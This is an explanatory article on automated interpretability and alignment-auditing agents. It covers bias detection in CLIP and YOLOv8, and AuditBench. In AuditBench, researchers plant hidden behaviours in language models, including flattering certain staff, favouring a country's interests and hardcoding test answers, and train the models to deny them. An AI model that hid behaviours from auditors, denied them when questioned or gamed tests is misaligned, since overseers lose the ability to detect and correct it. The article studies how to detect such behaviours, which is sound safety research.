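The result is more modest when the descriptions are compared with the correct answers. GPT-4 chose which of two descriptions of a detector, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, was closer to the correct one. At $\alpha = 0.9$ it chose SAIA's description 59%, 60% and 62% of the time against the three alternatives, where 50% would be a tie. SAIA's lead was smaller at $\alpha = 0.5$.

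A figure of 60% could still hide a large advantage on the hard cases. If both descriptions were equally good for 80% of the detectors and SAIA's was always better for the rest, the judge would prefer SAIA in

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 60\%$$

of choices. The same figure could also come from a slight advantage on every detector. Reporting how often each method named the right attribute would tell these apart.

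Li and colleagues do report this for the ten detectors that depend on two attributes. The full results also show how often each agent found only one attribute or neither.

| Detector | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Both required | MAIA-style | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Either is enough | SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Either is enough | MAIA-style | 60% | 40% | 0% |

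In three of its four failures in the third row, SAIA found neither attribute, so stopping too soon, which Li and colleagues suspect is the cause, can explain only one of them. For a detector that prefers benches that are wooden or on a beach, SAIA reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Park benches are often wooden, so this description probably predicted the scores fairly well without naming either attribute. With only five detectors of each type, the percentages are very rough.

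SAIA also did worse on the detectors with reversed stereotypes, although its scores improved with more rounds. Both the backbone and the image generator have learned stereotypes about who wears what. To test the generator's effect, Li and colleagues used a detector that responds more strongly to ties on men, and varied how often the generator drew a man when SAIA prompted it for "a person". SAIA found the bias every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, probably because it had few images of women for comparison.

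### Biases in CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA also found unintended dependencies in two widely used models. CLIP scores "teacher" higher when the background is a classroom, and "scientist" higher when the setting is a traditional laboratory. YOLOv8 detects pedestrians with higher confidence near a crosswalk, and cyclists with higher confidence when they are seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

These findings came from generated images, so the biases might not appear with photographs. If SAIA prompts the generator for a teacher in a classroom and a teacher in a park, the generator may also change the teacher's clothes, and CLIP could be responding to the clothes.

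Li and colleagues therefore collected photographs with and without each attribute. The table shows how much higher the average score was when the attribute was present. The two networks' scores are on different scales, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Network | Concept | Difference, generated images | Difference, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Teacher | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CLIP | Scientist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
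| CLIP | Wine glass | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8 | Cyclist | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The three differences for CLIP are smaller in photographs, and the two for YOLOv8 are much larger. The YOLOv8 differences may be larger because people on a crosswalk are closer to the camera than other pedestrians, and a detector finds large figures more easily, so the results don't show that YOLOv8's biases are worse than SAIA reported. Better tests would use photographs matched for the size of the person, or photographs edited to replace the crosswalk with plain road.

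Whether a dependency is a fault depends on how people use the model. A classroom is reasonable evidence that the adult in it is a teacher, so CLIP's preference could help someone searching a photo library. But it is dangerous if a car's detector is less likely to register people who are away from a crosswalk. SAIA leaves this judgement to the user.

### When an agent finds nothing

The paper *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* warns that "absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence". An agent can miss a bias because it never tests the relevant attribute, its image generator can't depict that attribute, or the effect is too small to detect in ten images. MAIA also examines one concept at a time, while a model such as CLIP can recognise thousands.

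Strictly speaking, a search that finds nothing is some evidence, and its strength depends on how often the agent finds biases that exist. Let $p$ be the probability of a bias before the search and $d$ the probability that the agent would find it. If the agent never reports a false bias, then

$$P(\text{bias} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.6$, the probability falls from 50% to 29%, which is still far too high to rule out a problem.

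The value of $d$ is also hard to know, because researchers can measure it only on biases they planted, which somebody had already thought of. An agent is likely to do worse on other biases.

### Audits of language models

Problems are even easier to miss in a language model, because an unwanted behaviour may appear in only one kind of conversation. Researchers call a search for such behaviours an *alignment audit*. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of colleagues who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three of the four teams found it. But such an exercise takes a lot of people's time, and the same people can't repeat it once they know the answer.

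Agents can repeat it as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2025, introduced three of them:

- An investigator, with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability, tries to work out what is wrong with a model. It found the hidden objective from the human exercise, but only in about one attempt in eight.
- An evaluation agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes. Of the tests it built, 88% measured the intended behaviour.
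- A red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours.

These agents have also found behaviours that nobody planted. While auditing Claude 4, the red-teaming agent found what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a tendency for some of the model's conversations to drift towards spiritual themes. Anthropic used auditing agents again for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

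Ten planted behaviours, or one hidden objective, are too few to show which tools an auditing agent needs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others need a particular context. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

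Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on chat transcripts in which an assistant shows the behaviour, and another on documents that describe an assistant with the behaviour. Many models then admitted to the behaviour when questioned, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger version of this training. They report that the stronger version cut the rate of confession from 51% to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from 9% to about 1% for those trained on transcripts.

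The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the target network, and in most tests it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and a language model decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target network with each tool.

With ten guesses, an agent that listed common faults without investigating would probably be right about some of these models, since its list would surely include flattery. The differences in success rate between tools are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

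### With and without access to internals

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then gave it three more tools for getting text from the model. In *text completion*, the model continues a text outside the chat format. In *user sampling*, it writes the user's next message. In *prefilling*, the agent chooses the first words of the model's reply.

| Tool | Agent writes every prompt | A second model writes many prompts |
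|---|---|---|
| Text completion | about 35% | 58.0% |
| User sampling | about 35% | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | about 35% | 51.6% |

None of the three tools helped when the agent had to write the prompts itself. They became the three best tools in the study when a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the replies.

The five tools that use the network's internals did less well. Three of them read activations, using SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles. The other two steer the model, either towards honesty or towards a state in which it is more likely to confess. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target network:

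| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | Stronger | Success falls by 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | Success falls by 3.8 points |

These averages make access to internals look worse than it is because they include steering towards honesty, which was harmful almost everywhere. Its success rate was 22.3%, 13 points below chat alone. The other four tools averaged roughly three points above chat alone across all the models. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the most useful, and SAE features and the logit lens added little.

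The three tools that read activations also worked only on 50 general prompts that the researchers had chosen in advance, so the agent couldn't use them on its own conversations. A model that flatters only Anthropic's staff may show nothing unusual on such prompts, and no internal tool helped the agent find that behaviour. With user sampling and a second model writing the prompts, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The target network generated messages from simulated users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training data had contained such users, and the agent then compared how the network treated people from different companies.

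Internal tools did help with a model that is sceptical of laws on AI. Using chat alone, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs on the version that was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. SAE features raised this to 8, because some were for AI governance and regulation and so gave the agent topics to ask about. Activation oracles raised it to 14. But two of the tools that need no internal access reached 15. The researchers had also tested and adjusted their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the results may overstate how well all the tools work.

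The way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects which tools seem to work. Text completion with a second model found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two sets of models trained on documents. Its overall average of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will tend to write similar documents when asked to continue a text, but one that developed an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training may have no such documents to reproduce.

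The hardest models to audit were those trained on transcripts and given the stronger training against confession. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Even these models may be easier to audit than one that developed a hidden behaviour without anyone planting it, because training on a single narrow behaviour tends to leave a clear trace in the activations.

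### Why a useful tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three causes.

Agents often make too little use of the tool they are given. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. The same tool reliably revealed some behaviours when a second model wrote the prompts, but the agent working alone succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. With prefilling, the agent often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which reveals nothing new.

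A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. The researchers gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, whose standard scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read the summaries asked the target network about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours.

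Petri helped the agent recognise some behaviours, such as deferring to users' mistakes, which it identified in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But the agent recognised models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Steering towards honesty misled agents more directly, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

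The remaining cause is that the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from useful evidence or fail to follow it up. One model writes code that passes a programming test by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE tool showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries clearly described a model that grows more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agent interpreted this as sycophancy and submitted the wrong answer.

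Agents showed the same weakness in SAEScientist-Bench and *Unsatz*. An agent built on a more capable model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Until then, a tool that passes its own tests still needs to be tested with the agent that will use it.
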